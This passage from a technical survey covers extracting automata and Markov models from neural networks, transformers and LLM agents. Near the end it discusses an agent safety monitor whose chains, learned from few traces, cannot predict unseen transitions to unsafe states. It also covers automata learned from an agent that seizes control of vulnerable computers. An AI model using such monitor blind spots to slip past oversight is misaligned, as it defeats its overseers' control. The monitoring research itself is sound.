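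Suppose a network accepts every string of 0s and 1s except those with two 1s in a row. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The network accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so the first automaton has one state and accepts everything. It has no missing rows but is wrong. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "11", and the algorithm adds the suffix "1" to the table. The network accepts this suffix after the empty prefix but rejects it after the prefix "1", so the two prefixes belong to different states. Extending "1" by another 1 reveals a third state, for strings that already contain "11". The finished automaton has three states and six transitions.

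With $n$ states, $k$ tokens and $m$ suffixes, the table has $m(nk+1)$ cells, because it includes the empty prefix and one extended prefix for each transition. The example has $2 \times 7 = 14$ cells. *An $L^*$ Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) applies the same procedure to weighted automata and fills the empty cells by querying the weight of each string.

Learning from chosen strings can be far more efficient than learning from random ones. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) notes that deterministic automata are hard to learn from random labelled examples, whatever representation the learner uses. In 2019, Weiss and colleagues cited a sample-based method that needs about 13 million samples to learn a probabilistic automaton with two states and two symbols. The table for an automaton of that size has only five prefixes.

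### Searching for counterexamples

The equivalence query is the hard part because no one can compare a network with an automaton on every string. The simplest substitute is random sampling. In their 2019 experiments, Weiss and colleagues limited each equivalence query to 500 samples. If 500 independent samples contain no counterexample, a researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.6% of strings drawn the same way would be counterexamples. Random sampling could therefore easily miss a wrong transition that few strings use.

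The 2018 method searches more deliberately, by comparing the automaton with a second, rougher model of the network. The states of the rougher model are regions of the network's internal vectors, starting with a single region that contains them all. The method follows both models together from the start, one token at a time. If the automaton and the network classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton, either the automaton or the rougher model must be wrong.

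To settle such a conflict, the method finds a suffix for which the automaton gives different answers after the two strings, and runs both extended strings through the network. If the network's answer differs from the automaton's on either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network also treats the two original strings differently, so the region is too coarse and the method splits it. The first split is more aggressive, but each later split adds only one region, so the rough model grows only where the network's behaviour requires it.

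Weiss and colleagues tested this search on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses among ordinary letters. Within a 400-second limit, the search produced automata that handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the networks' training strings. With random sampling, the automata handled only two or three levels and agreed on 87% and 94% of the strings. A random string rarely contains deeply nested parentheses, so random sampling seldom triggers the transitions between the deeper levels.

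The search also found behaviour that ordinary test data had missed. One network that classified simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

However, the search never produced a useful automaton for this email network. After 178 seconds the automaton had 134 states and close to chance accuracy on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out. Weiss and colleagues always used the shortest available counterexample because long ones often made the automata much larger without making them more accurate.

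Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to weighted automata in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. They used regression on the network's internal states to decide which candidate counterexamples to try first.

### Tolerating small differences

A network that predicts the next token gives slightly different probabilities after almost every prefix, so an exact comparison would make nearly every prefix a separate state. In 2019, Weiss and colleagues treated two prefixes as equivalent if none of the compared probabilities differed by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. Under this rule, two prefixes can each match a third without matching each other. For example, a probability of 0.50 is within 0.1 of 0.58, and 0.58 is within 0.1 of 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 differ by 0.16. The algorithm therefore keeps splitting groups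 of prefixes until every pair in a group is within the tolerance and no token leads from one group to two others.

When the same state and input can lead to different next states, query learning splits the state, whereas clustering would record the proportion of each outcome. After splitting, each transition has only one outcome, but the automaton can end up with many more states. Weiss and colleagues applied their method to networks trained on ten data sets from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition. On seven of them, the automaton had at least 4,987 states when the algorithm reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes, so almost every prefix had its own state.

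Such an automaton has many transitions but little evidence for most of them. The SPiCe data set with the largest alphabet has 60 symbols, so an automaton with 5,000 states needs 300,000 transitions. The 5,000 prefixes in the table directly determine at most 4,999 of these, or 1.7%. For the rest, the algorithm matches the extended prefix to an existing state. In practice it picks arbitrarily among the states within the tolerance, or among all states if none are.

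The algorithm also skips some rare transitions by design. It doesn't explore an extended prefix if the network gives the last token a probability below a threshold, usually 0.01. A trained network seldom assigns a probability of exactly zero to an impossible token, and following such tokens could lead to many "junk" states. The threshold is sensible for a model of typical behaviour, but a researcher looking for unusual behaviour would have to lower it.

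Weiss and colleagues also built n-gram models, which predict the next token from the last few tokens, using counts from five million ordinary samples for each SPiCe data set. These models came closest to the network on six of the ten data sets. On the data set with 60 symbols, their most likely next token differed from the network's in 29% of cases, compared with 59% for query learning. Query learning did better on three small synthetic languages, and it perfectly recovered the structure of three others in which the next token can depend on the whole string so far.

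### Query learning compared with clustering

Zhang and colleagues compared their clustering method with the 2019 query learner on the same ten SPiCe data sets, whose alphabets have 4 to 60 symbols.

| Method | What it uses | Average consistency rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query learning | Outputs | 0.59 | 427 s |
| Clustering | Internal vectors | 0.75 | 54 s |
| Clustering | Outputs | 0.62 | 48 s |

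Clustering with internal vectors agreed with the network more often than query learning did on nine of the ten data sets. On the other, which had 60 symbols, clustering reached 0.36 agreement and query learning 0.41. Query learning uses only the network's outputs. When clustering was also limited to outputs, its average lead shrank from 0.16 to 0.03, and each method was more accurate on five data sets. Most of clustering's accuracy advantage therefore came from its access to internal vectors, but it was still faster.

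The comparison may also understate what query learning can do, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with default settings. Weiss and colleagues adjusted the settings for three data sets in their 2019 experiments, and their results correspond to an average agreement of 0.63. They trained their own networks and tested on strings sampled from those networks, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

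The results on parentheses and email addresses favoured query learning much more strongly. Weiss and colleagues tried a simple k-means extraction with up to 100 clusters on the same networks. For parentheses, its best automata matched the rule only roughly, to three levels of nesting, and for email addresses its automaton rejected everything. These networks had learned strict rules that depend on rare strings, whereas most of the SPiCe networks had learned looser statistical patterns. Query learning seems best suited to a network that behaves like a small automaton.

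### One query for each missing row

Access prefixes are also useful for an automaton built by clustering. The researcher keeps the existing abstract states, finds a recorded prefix that ended in the state with the missing transition, appends the word for that transition, and observes which state the network reaches. This requires no equivalence queries or new states.

The vocabulary of Wei and colleagues' news automaton is small enough that every missing row could be observed with little computation. The automaton has 812,680 rows, of which about 730,000 are probably missing. If the average prefix has five words, running each prefix with its extra word takes about 4.4 million steps, or 21 times as many as one pass through the training titles. If the researcher has saved the network's internal vector after each prefix, each missing row needs only one new step, and the total falls to about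 three and a half passes.

One observation is enough to determine a row only if every concrete state in the abstract state moves to the same next abstract state on that word. The row for "health" in Zhang and colleagues' news automaton has more than one destination, so a single query would show only one of them and give it a probability of 1. With 100 randomly chosen prefixes that reach that abstract state, the standard error of the row's largest probability, 56%, would be about 5 percentage points. Repeating a query with the same prefix adds no information, because the network always responds the same way.

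A practical compromise is to query each missing row from a few different prefixes. If they all lead to the same state, the researcher can probably stop. There is still some risk, because if a second destination has 20% of the weight, five observations would miss it about a third of the time. If the prefixes lead to different states, the row needs more observations, or the abstract state is too coarse.

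### Loading an internal vector

A researcher with access to the network's internals can start from a saved vector instead of running the prefix again. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) did this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* with a recurrent network that reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. They treat the vector after each string as a state and merge vectors that are almost identical. To find each transition, they apply the network's update to the state's vector and one of the two symbols.

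The training data contained every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in all. With only two symbols, a researcher can list all the short strings and follow both transitions from each. Early in training, the extracted automaton was a tree in which different strings led to different states. Later, many of the vectors merged until every transition led to an existing state, so the finite automaton covered every possible input. The network then gave correct answers for strings far longer than any in its training data. Listing all the short strings is impractical for ordinary language, since the 20,317 words in the news vocabulary allow about 413 million two-word beginnings.

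A saved vector is a state the network has reached, but a constructed vector, such as the centre of a cluster, may be one that no input can produce. The centre is an average of reachable vectors, and the network's equations don't guarantee that this average is reachable.

An LSTM shows how this can fail. Each of its units stores two numbers, a cell value $c$ that carries memory and a hidden value $h$ that feeds the output. They satisfy

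$$h = o \cdot \tanh(c),$$

where $o$ is a gate between 0 and 1, so $h$ and $c$ always have the same sign. Suppose one vector in a cluster has $c = 4$ and $o = 0.1$, which gives $h \approx 0.10$, and another has $c = -1$ and $o = 0.9$, which gives $h \approx -0.69$. Their average has $c = 1.5$ and $h \approx -0.29$. These signs differ, so no sentence could ever put the unit in that condition. The network would still compute a next vector from it, and the researcher could mistake the result for a real transition.

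The safest choice is to load saved vectors, including both the hidden state and the cell state for an LSTM. This matters even more when the abstract states are clusters of outputs, because the centre of such a cluster is not an internal vector.

### Dividing observations among the rows

When many rows need more than one observation, a researcher can use the early results to decide where to look next. This is called active sampling. Suppose that row $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of the steps in ordinary text, and that its most common destination has probability $p_i$. A standard rule for dividing a sample among groups gives each row a number of observations proportional to

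$$w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Under this rule, a row that accounts for 1% of steps and leads to two states equally often needs about as many observations as one that accounts for 4% of steps and leads to the same state 98% of the time. The probabilities are unknown at first, so the researcher starts with a few observations of each row and adjusts how the rest are divided among the rows as results come in.

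The rule gives few observations to rare states, because errors there have little effect on typical text. A researcher who cares about unusual behaviour would do better to give every row the same weight $w_i$. A recurrent network has to reach a rare state only once, whereas a researcher who can only observe a process must wait for the state to recur. Starting from one saved vector, the researcher can test the network's response to every word in the news vocabulary in 20,317 further steps. But these observations all share one history, so they may not represent other vectors in the same state.

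### Keeping the mutations that trigger something new

If no recorded prefix reaches the state, or the inputs are images or sound, coverage-guided mutation is an alternative. Du and colleagues borrowed the idea from software testing. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Start a queue with inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Take one input from the queue and choose a random alteration, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise.
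3. Produce several altered copies, run them through the network and record the abstract states and transitions they trigger.
4. If the network misclassifies a copy, save it as an adversarial example.
5. If the network classifies a copy correctly and the copy triggers a state or transition that the queue has not yet covered, add it to the queue.
6. Repeat until the time runs out.

The procedure makes random changes rather than aiming at one particular transition. It builds on the changes that increase coverage, so it can reach a rare transition through a series of small steps. For extraction, a researcher would have no reason to exclude the misclassified copies from the queue, since the automaton should describe the network's errors too.

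Du and colleagues ran the procedure for six hours on MNIST-LSTM, the handwritten-digit classifier, starting from 100 images and using the 3 × 10 grid. One version kept images that triggered new transitions, another kept images that reached new states, and a third made random changes without using coverage. The results are averages over five runs.

| Inputs | Transitions covered | Transitions covered, weighted | States covered | Adversarial images |
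|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 starting images | 15.1% | 77.8% | 54.6% | – |
| Transition guidance | 96.4% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 41,614 |
| Random mutation | 73.9% | 98.0% | 86.2% | 2,219 |
| State guidance | 53.4% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 87,596 |

Transition guidance covered about 1,400 more transitions than random mutation, but these were rare, accounting for only 1.9% of the steps in training. State guidance covered fewer transitions than random mutation, even though it reached almost every state. Presumably its queue stopped growing once few new states remained, while transition guidance still had thousands of transitions to find. The order was the same on a similar network, MNIST-GRU, where transition guidance covered 94%, random mutation 72% and state guidance 43%.

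### How much of this was new

These coverage scores count only transitions that occurred in training, so a model built from the training data would already contain them all. The increase from 15% to 96% shows that guided mutation is good at reaching a given list of transitions from a small set of images, but not that it added any missing transitions to the model.

Boundary coverage is the share of empty grid cells near the visited region that the inputs reach, and it gives some evidence about new behaviour. With transition guidance, the images reached 2.0% of the empty cells within three steps of the visited region and 0.75% of those within six. Random mutation did nearly as well, with 1.9% and 0.69%, and state guidance reached 1.5% and 0.56%. For all three methods, the percentage fell by a factor of about 2.7 when the distance doubled, as would be expected if none of them reached a new cell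 more than three steps away. Six hours of mutation thus found few new states, and all or nearly all of them were close to visited ones.

Most of the possible transitions between known states never occurred in training. The altered images may have triggered hundreds or thousands of these, but Du and colleagues did not count them. That count would matter more for extraction than the results they reported. A researcher could change step 5 to keep an image whenever it triggers a transition absent from the extraction data. For an automaton with a matrix for each word, the targets would be the missing rows.

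### Following the gradient to a state

Random changes are inefficient when only a very specific change would reach the desired state. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates which small change to the input would move the network's internal values in a chosen direction. Part of its search tries to make each hidden value the largest in its vector at some point, concentrating on values that are already close to the largest.

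The choice of target matters because a search loses its guidance once every target has been reached. An older measure counts how many individual neurons an input activates. When Guo and colleagues adapted it to a language model, four inputs activated all 20 units it counted. The measure could then no longer guide the search, which found no adversarial inputs. State guidance may also have run out of new targets in the experiments on digits, but far more slowly.

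The gradient search could also aim at an abstract state by reducing the distance between the network's vector and a saved vector from that state. The researcher can apply the calculated change directly to sound, but in text a small change to a word's vector seldom produces another word's vector, so Guo and colleagues repeatedly rescale the change and use the nearest legal input. That word may move the network less than predicted, or in another direction, so the researcher has to run the new sentence to see which state it reaches.

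### Whether coverage finds faults

Researchers disagree about whether covering more of a neural network during testing reveals more of its faults, as covering more of a program is supposed to do in ordinary software testing. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found that several early coverage measures were only weakly related to errors. In one study they describe, Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and misclassification on natural inputs, and attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the adversarial changes in the inputs.

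The experiments on digits fit this explanation. Random mutation covered more transitions than state guidance but found only a fortieth as many adversarial images. Du and colleagues suggest that reaching new states helps find errors. State coverage alone cannot account for the difference, however, because transition guidance reached as many states as state guidance but found fewer than half as many adversarial images.

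Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) defend coverage measures that use the states of an extracted model in *DeepCover*. In recurrent networks that classify digits and spoken commands, they found that accuracy on the inputs covered by their measures differed significantly from overall accuracy. They also used features of the extracted states to predict which inputs the network would get wrong. Their predictor ranked a random error as riskier than a random correct answer more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that some extracted states are more prone to error than others. But a test set with higher coverage won't necessarily find more errors, because the additional states it reaches may be ones the network handles well.

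The dispute matters less for extraction than for testing, because a new transition is useful to the extracted model whether or not the network makes an error on the input that triggered it. The more serious limitation for extraction is that most of the evidence comes from images. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 of the 89 papers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Few papers studied recurrent networks or transformers, and coverage-guided testing of GPT-style language models remained largely unexplored.

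## Transition gaps in transformers and language-model agents

A recurrent network's concrete state is a single vector that it passes from each token to the next. The closest counterpart in a transformer is the whole record of what it has computed for the earlier tokens. This record grows with every token, so it never repeats within a text, and a transition table built from whole records would have hardly any rows with more than one observation. Researchers therefore build abstract states from something smaller, and their choice affects how many transitions are missing.

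### What takes the place of the recurrent vector

Most researchers cluster activations, the vectors that the transformer's layers compute at the current token, into states. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 4,096 activations, or 131,072 numbers per token, which *LUNA* compresses before dividing them into states. *LUNA* uses 200 to 600 clusters and does not distinguish between tokens, so its tables have between 40,000 and 360,000 possible transitions. If each token in a vocabulary of 32,000 had its own matrix, 600 clusters would need 19.2 million rows, one for each pair of cluster and token.

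The activations at one token also omit some of the information that determines the next activations. Two contexts can produce the same activations at their last token but different ones after the same next token, because the transformer also attends to earlier positions. Fine enough states would give each token a single destination in a recurrent network, but in a transformer even a state that contains a single set of activations can have several destinations for the same token.

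A researcher who cannot see the activations can instead group contexts by the model's next-token probabilities. Like a classifier's outputs, these probabilities can hide differences that matter later. For example, a model may give similar probabilities for the next word after "the red" and "(the red", but only the second text needs a closing bracket. Coarse grouping merges such contexts and leaves few missing transitions. With a strict tolerance, almost every context becomes its own state, as happened when query learning was applied to most of the SPiCe data sets, and nearly every row of the transition table is empty.

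An agent's run divides naturally into labelled steps, such as a plan, a tool call or a retry. One of the chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* has six labels and two final outcomes, which gives only 48 possible transitions. A transition table this small fills quickly, although the 95% intervals for its probabilities are typically 11 percentage points wide, and as wide as 31 points where data is scarce. The drawback of such broad labels is that "tool call" covers both a first search and the fifth repetition of a failed one.

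### Small transformers with a known answer

For real language, nobody knows the true transitions, so nobody can check an extracted table against them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* gets round this by training small transformers on artificial sequences from a hidden Markov model, which moves between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols from each. The true transition matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.20 & 0.10 & 0 \\ 0.10 & 0.60 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0 & 0.20 & 0.70 & 0.10 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

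The main experiment keeps the matrix fixed and varies how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state. Under easy observability, three of the four states emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. Under hard observability, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

The experiment trained 15 two-layer transformers, five for each level of observability. Training stopped once a model's average loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor's (a nat is a unit of log-probability). K-means then sorted the activations at one fixed point in the network into four clusters, and the known hidden states served to match each cluster to a state. On 160 new sequences of 40 symbols, the experiment counted the transitions between clusters and compared the resulting matrix $\hat{T}$ with the true one:

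$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij}\log\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat{T}_{ij}}.$$

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rows, which is zero for a perfect match. The controls repeated the comparison with activations from an untrained transformer, with the recovered states in shuffled order, and with random states.

| Observability | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled states | Random states |
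|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

Missing data cannot explain the poor results. The 160 sequences contain 6,240 transitions for a table of 16 cells, an average of 390 per cell. Yet a table with 0.25 in every cell would score 0.367, and the tables counted under hard observability did hardly better. The tables may also include transitions that the true process never makes, which are those from state 1 to state 4 and from state 3 to state 1. The clusters matched the hidden state only 49% of the time under easy observability and 29% under hard, and each mismatch can add a count to a cell that should be empty.

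The best result came under easy observability, where the trained transformers' table was much closer to the truth than shuffled or random states, but an untrained transformer's table was almost as close. Even random weights give different symbols different activations, and here the latest symbol largely reveals the hidden state. The table is therefore a fair description of the process that produced the data, but it is not evidence that training created the states. Training clearly helped only under medium observability, by 0.049 on average and in all five runs.

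The failure under hard observability is less informative than it looks, because the transformers in that regime may have learned very little about the hidden process. The published emission probabilities imply that knowing the hidden state exactly would lower the average loss by only about 0.02 nats per token. A model that always predicted the symbols' overall frequencies would therefore also have met the stopping rule.

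A second transition matrix, in which the states tend to follow one another in a cycle, gave the same order, with values of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466, compared with 0.408 for random states.

### Whether the current state is enough

A transition table assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. The Markov-order test in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* checks this by predicting each next cluster in three ways: from the clusters' overall frequencies, from the current cluster, and from the current and previous clusters together. The first two columns of figures below show the reduction in loss on new sequences, in nats, from adding the current cluster and then the previous one.

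| Observability | Gain from current cluster | Further gain from previous cluster | Output change, same-cluster swap | Output change, different-cluster swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.104 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.0004 | slightly negative | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Under easy observability, the current cluster helps and the previous one adds little, so a table with one row per state is a reasonable approximation. It is still weak, because the true hidden states would give a gain of about 0.32 nats, three times as much as the clusters give.

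*Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies a similar test to its agent chains, with a penalty for the extra parameters that a longer memory needs. It also reports results on 15 artificial data sets in which the next step depended partly on the step before the current one. The order test rejected the simple chain in all 15, but a comparison of how long successful runs took rejected it in none. The order test is therefore necessary, because a chain can reproduce an agent's overall results and still have the wrong memory length.

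Sparse data also weakens the order test. With four clusters, a table conditioned on the previous two states needs 16 rows, but with 600 clusters it would need 360,000, most of them empty. When there are many clusters, the test may find no dependence on earlier states only because there was too little data to detect it.

### Swapping activations between sequences

The last two columns of the table show how much the transformer's predicted symbol probabilities changed when the activation at one position was replaced with an activation from another sequence. This tests whether the clusters matter to the transformer's own predictions. If a cluster groups activations that have similar effects on those predictions, a replacement from the same cluster should change them little. Under easy observability, a replacement from a different cluster changed the probabilities 27 times as much as one from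 the same cluster. Under hard observability, it changed them only three times as much, and both changes were tiny.

A harsher version replaced the activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the output with what the matching hidden state would emit. Under easy observability, the right centre reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. Under hard observability, the choice of centre made almost no difference (0.0223 for the right one and 0.0228 for a wrong one).

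Thus a well-filled transition table can fail to describe anything the model learned, and adding inputs would not expose the problem. Someone who extracts a table from a real language model has no true matrix to compare it with, but can still shuffle the states, repeat the extraction on an untrained copy and swap activations. These controls take little work compared with the extraction. The k-means clustering in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* had the further advantage of being given the correct number of states.

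### Markov models of larger language models

*LUNA* tried 180 combinations of settings on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which were small even in 2023. Its grids ranged from 125 cells to 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion. No data set could fill a grid of that size, yet the huge grids were among the best at detecting adversarial inputs. *LUNA* detects these by averaging the probabilities of the transitions that an input triggers. A low average suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. With Alpaca-7b, four of the five best settings used grids of at least 10 billion cells, and the best of them ranked a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one 83% of the time.

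For this purpose, a missing transition is useful because it marks the input as unfamiliar, and filling the gap with plausible values would weaken that signal. However, the approach was fragile. The average score for Alpaca-7b was 59%, where guessing gives 50%, and transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and adversarial inputs in only about half of the settings.

In *PoLLMgraph*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one Markov chain to the traces of true answers and another to those of false ones, then judged a new answer true or false by which chain gave it the higher probability. They used fewer than 100 labelled answers. If each answer had 25 tokens, these would provide at most 2,400 transitions, but the two chains' transition tables would have 31,250 cells in total even with only 125 states each. An answer that needed a transition missing from both tables would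 get a probability of zero from both chains, unless the researcher smoothed the tables.

The plain chains scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a layer of hidden states above the clusters raised the score to between 0.83 and 0.88. Zhu and colleagues present their method as an analysis of the model's state transitions, but their simplified formula for scoring an answer drops the dependence of each hidden state on the one before. With $y$ for the label "true" or "false", $o_t$ for the observed cluster at token $t$ and $s$ for a hidden state, the probability of the trace becomes

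$$\Pr(o_1,\ldots,o_n \mid y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid y)\,\Pr(o_t \mid s).$$

The product does not depend on the order of the clusters. Transitions still affect how the hidden states are fitted, but the method separates true from false answers by how often each hidden state occurs. These frequencies require far fewer estimates than two full transition tables, which may explain much of the improvement.

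*LUNA* found the opposite. Its five best settings on every task were plain Markov chains without hidden states. It tested different models and scored answers differently, so the two results do not directly conflict. For false answers, *LUNA* also relied on a score for each state and did not use the transitions. Neither result on false answers is therefore good evidence that an extracted transition table captures how a language model makes errors.

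### Automata learned from twenty runs

Agents produce far shorter traces than language models, and each run costs money. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learned automata from an agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable computers. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run. A language model reduced each turn to a pair of category labels, one for the command and one for its result, such as "the list of permissions shows an exploitable setting".

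They did not fix the states in advance. Their learning algorithm, Alergia, starts with a tree in which runs share a path for as long as their labels agree. It then merges nodes that have the same label and similar continuations. In the algorithm's original test, two nodes visited $n_1$ and $n_2$ times count as different only if the shares of visits followed by some particular step differ by more than

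$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one visit to the first node and 19 to the second, the threshold is 1.67, but two shares can differ by at most 1. The test therefore cannot distinguish a node that only one run reached from any other node with the same label. Even two equally common nodes need at least eight visits each before the test can distinguish them. Behaviour that occurs in few runs therefore keeps its own state only if its labels are unusual. Otherwise the algorithm merges its state into a more common one, and the automaton predicts that the agent will continue as it usually does from there. This merging fills gaps much as borrowing from a similar state does, and it can create paths that no run followed.

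The automaton omits any behaviour that occurs in none of the runs. An approach that the agent takes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 runs. For one machine, every observed path in the automaton appears to end in full control. Even if all 20 runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The larger automata are also sparse. One has 57 states and therefore 3,249 possible transitions, and 400 turns can cover at most 12% of them.

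Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then remove more of the rare behaviour to make the automata readable. One method keeps only the most probable transitions out of each state, deletes states that can no longer lead to success, and merges states that form loops. It reduced an automaton from 41 states to seven. One important step, reading a particular file, kept its own state but also became part of a merged state, so the reduced automaton shows only part of its role. The full automaton is better for studying what the agent might do when things go wrong.

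Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the automata to suggest actions, one at a time, to a much smaller language model on the same tasks. Its success rate rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. This shows that the automata's common paths to success are real, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the rarer transitions.

### Monitors built from thirty traces

Wang and colleagues learned each chain in ProbGuard, their safety monitor for agents, from 30 traces, although their accuracy guarantee requires at least 185. They warn that sparse traces can make a reachable state seem unreachable. This is the most dangerous kind of gap for a monitor, because a missing transition to an unsafe state makes the risk look like zero.

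The household robots move steadily from one stage of a task to the next, and the researchers smooth every transition in those tests that the experts consider possible. Simulated cars are harder to model because the monitor records a state every tenth of a second. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves between states have a probability below 0.00001. Suppose a car spent a minute in one state in each of 30 traces, or 18,000 steps in all. Adding 1 to the count of an unseen move would give it a probability of about 0.00006, at least five times its true value. Over a long drive, such errors could dominate the predicted risk. The researchers ran the driving tests without smoothing, so the monitor cannot predict a danger that never occurred in its traces.

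The monitor was still useful within the situations it had learned. At the most lenient setting, it warned before every violation in seven driving scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. However, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, so some were too late to act on. A stricter setting gave earlier warnings in three scenarios but flagged 75% of the safe drives.

### Missing branches in robot demonstrations

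Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, use the term "transition sparsity" for the same problem in robotics. They cluster a robot's observations into symbols and learn a finite-state controller from recorded demonstrations of tasks such as inserting a peg or stacking blocks. Their method adapts query learning, but it can answer a query only by looking up what followed similar histories in the recordings. If no demonstration contains a particular combination of state and symbol, the controller has no transition for it. Ginn and colleagues could avoid this by feeding synthetic strings to their trained network.

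To find missing branches, Pan and colleagues check the controller against test trajectories. If no path through the controller matches both the symbols and the actions of a trajectory, they take every prefix of that trajectory up to the point of failure, add the corresponding histories as new states, and rebuild the transitions. The trajectory acts like a counterexample in query learning, except that it comes from a recording rather than a search. The repair can add a branch that the first version of the controller lacked, such as a second place from which to pick up a block, but it cannot reveal how the robot should respond to a situation absent from the recordings.

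## How added inputs change the extracted transition weights

Added inputs can change transition rows that already had plenty of data, even though the network stays fixed. A row averages the network's responses over all the concrete states in one abstract state, and the inputs determine how much each concrete state counts. If new inputs reach the same abstract state by different routes, the average shifts.

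### A row as a weighted average

Let $s$ be a concrete state inside abstract state $i$, let $g(s,\sigma)$ be the network's next vector after it reads token $\sigma$, and let $\phi$ be the abstraction function. Of all the times the network read $\sigma$ in state $i$, let $w_\sigma(s)$ be the share that happened at $s$. The transition row is then

$$E_\sigma(i,j) = \sum_{s \in i} w_\sigma(s)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{\phi(g(s,\sigma)) = j\}.$$

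This gives the same numbers as counting transitions, but it separates the weights, which depend only on the inputs, from the indicator $\mathbb{1}$, which depends on the network and the grouping. The indicator is 1 if the network moves from $s$ to state $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an abstract state contains two concrete states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. When the network reads a certain token, it always moves from $s_1$ to state B and from $s_2$ to state C. In natural text, it reads that token 90 times in $s_1$ and 10 times in $s_2$. In an equal number of added inputs, it reads the token 30 times in $s_1$ and 70 times in $s_2$.

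| Inputs | Visits to $s_1$ | Visits to $s_2$ | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Added | 30 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both together | 120 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

More inputs of the same kind make the shift larger. With 1,000 added visits instead of 100, the probability of B falls to about 0.35, and it approaches 0.3 as more visits are added.

The shift can reverse a prediction. Suppose B gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.7, C gives it 0.1, and the token is the last word of a sentence. If all the automaton's weight is on the shared abstract state, "positive" scores 0.64 with the natural row and 0.46 with the combined row. The natural row matches the network's label on 90% of such natural sentences, and the combined row on only 10%. On the added sentences, the combined row matches on 70% and the natural row on 30%.

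The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which two states that are grouped together lead to different next states under the same action. The agent's previous action determines which of the two states it is in, so the grouped model cannot predict the next state without knowing that action. The grouped model's transitions are defined in the paper as a weighted average, so different weights give different models of the same system.

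The weights often come from how frequently the agent visits each state, as in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these frequencies change as the agent learns, so the transitions between grouped states change while the true transitions stay fixed. Adding inputs to an extraction has a similar effect because it changes how the data are distributed but not how the network responds at each point.

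### When known rows stay the same

If every concrete state in the group moves to the same abstract state on a token, the weights have no effect. In the example, if $s_2$ also led to B, B's probability in that row would be 1 whether the visits split 90 to 10 or 30 to 70. Added data could then fill missing rows without altering known ones.

This is a strict case of the lumpability condition from the second section, which requires only that states in the same group have equal total probabilities of moving to each group. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) gives a three-state example in which states 1 and 2 are grouped. State 1 moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and state 2 does so with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their individual transitions differ, but both stay in the group with probability 1/2, so the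 grouped probabilities are the same however the two states are weighted.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that this condition is necessary and sufficient for strong lumpability. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) defines a chain as strongly lumpable if the grouped process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if it is a Markov chain from at least one.

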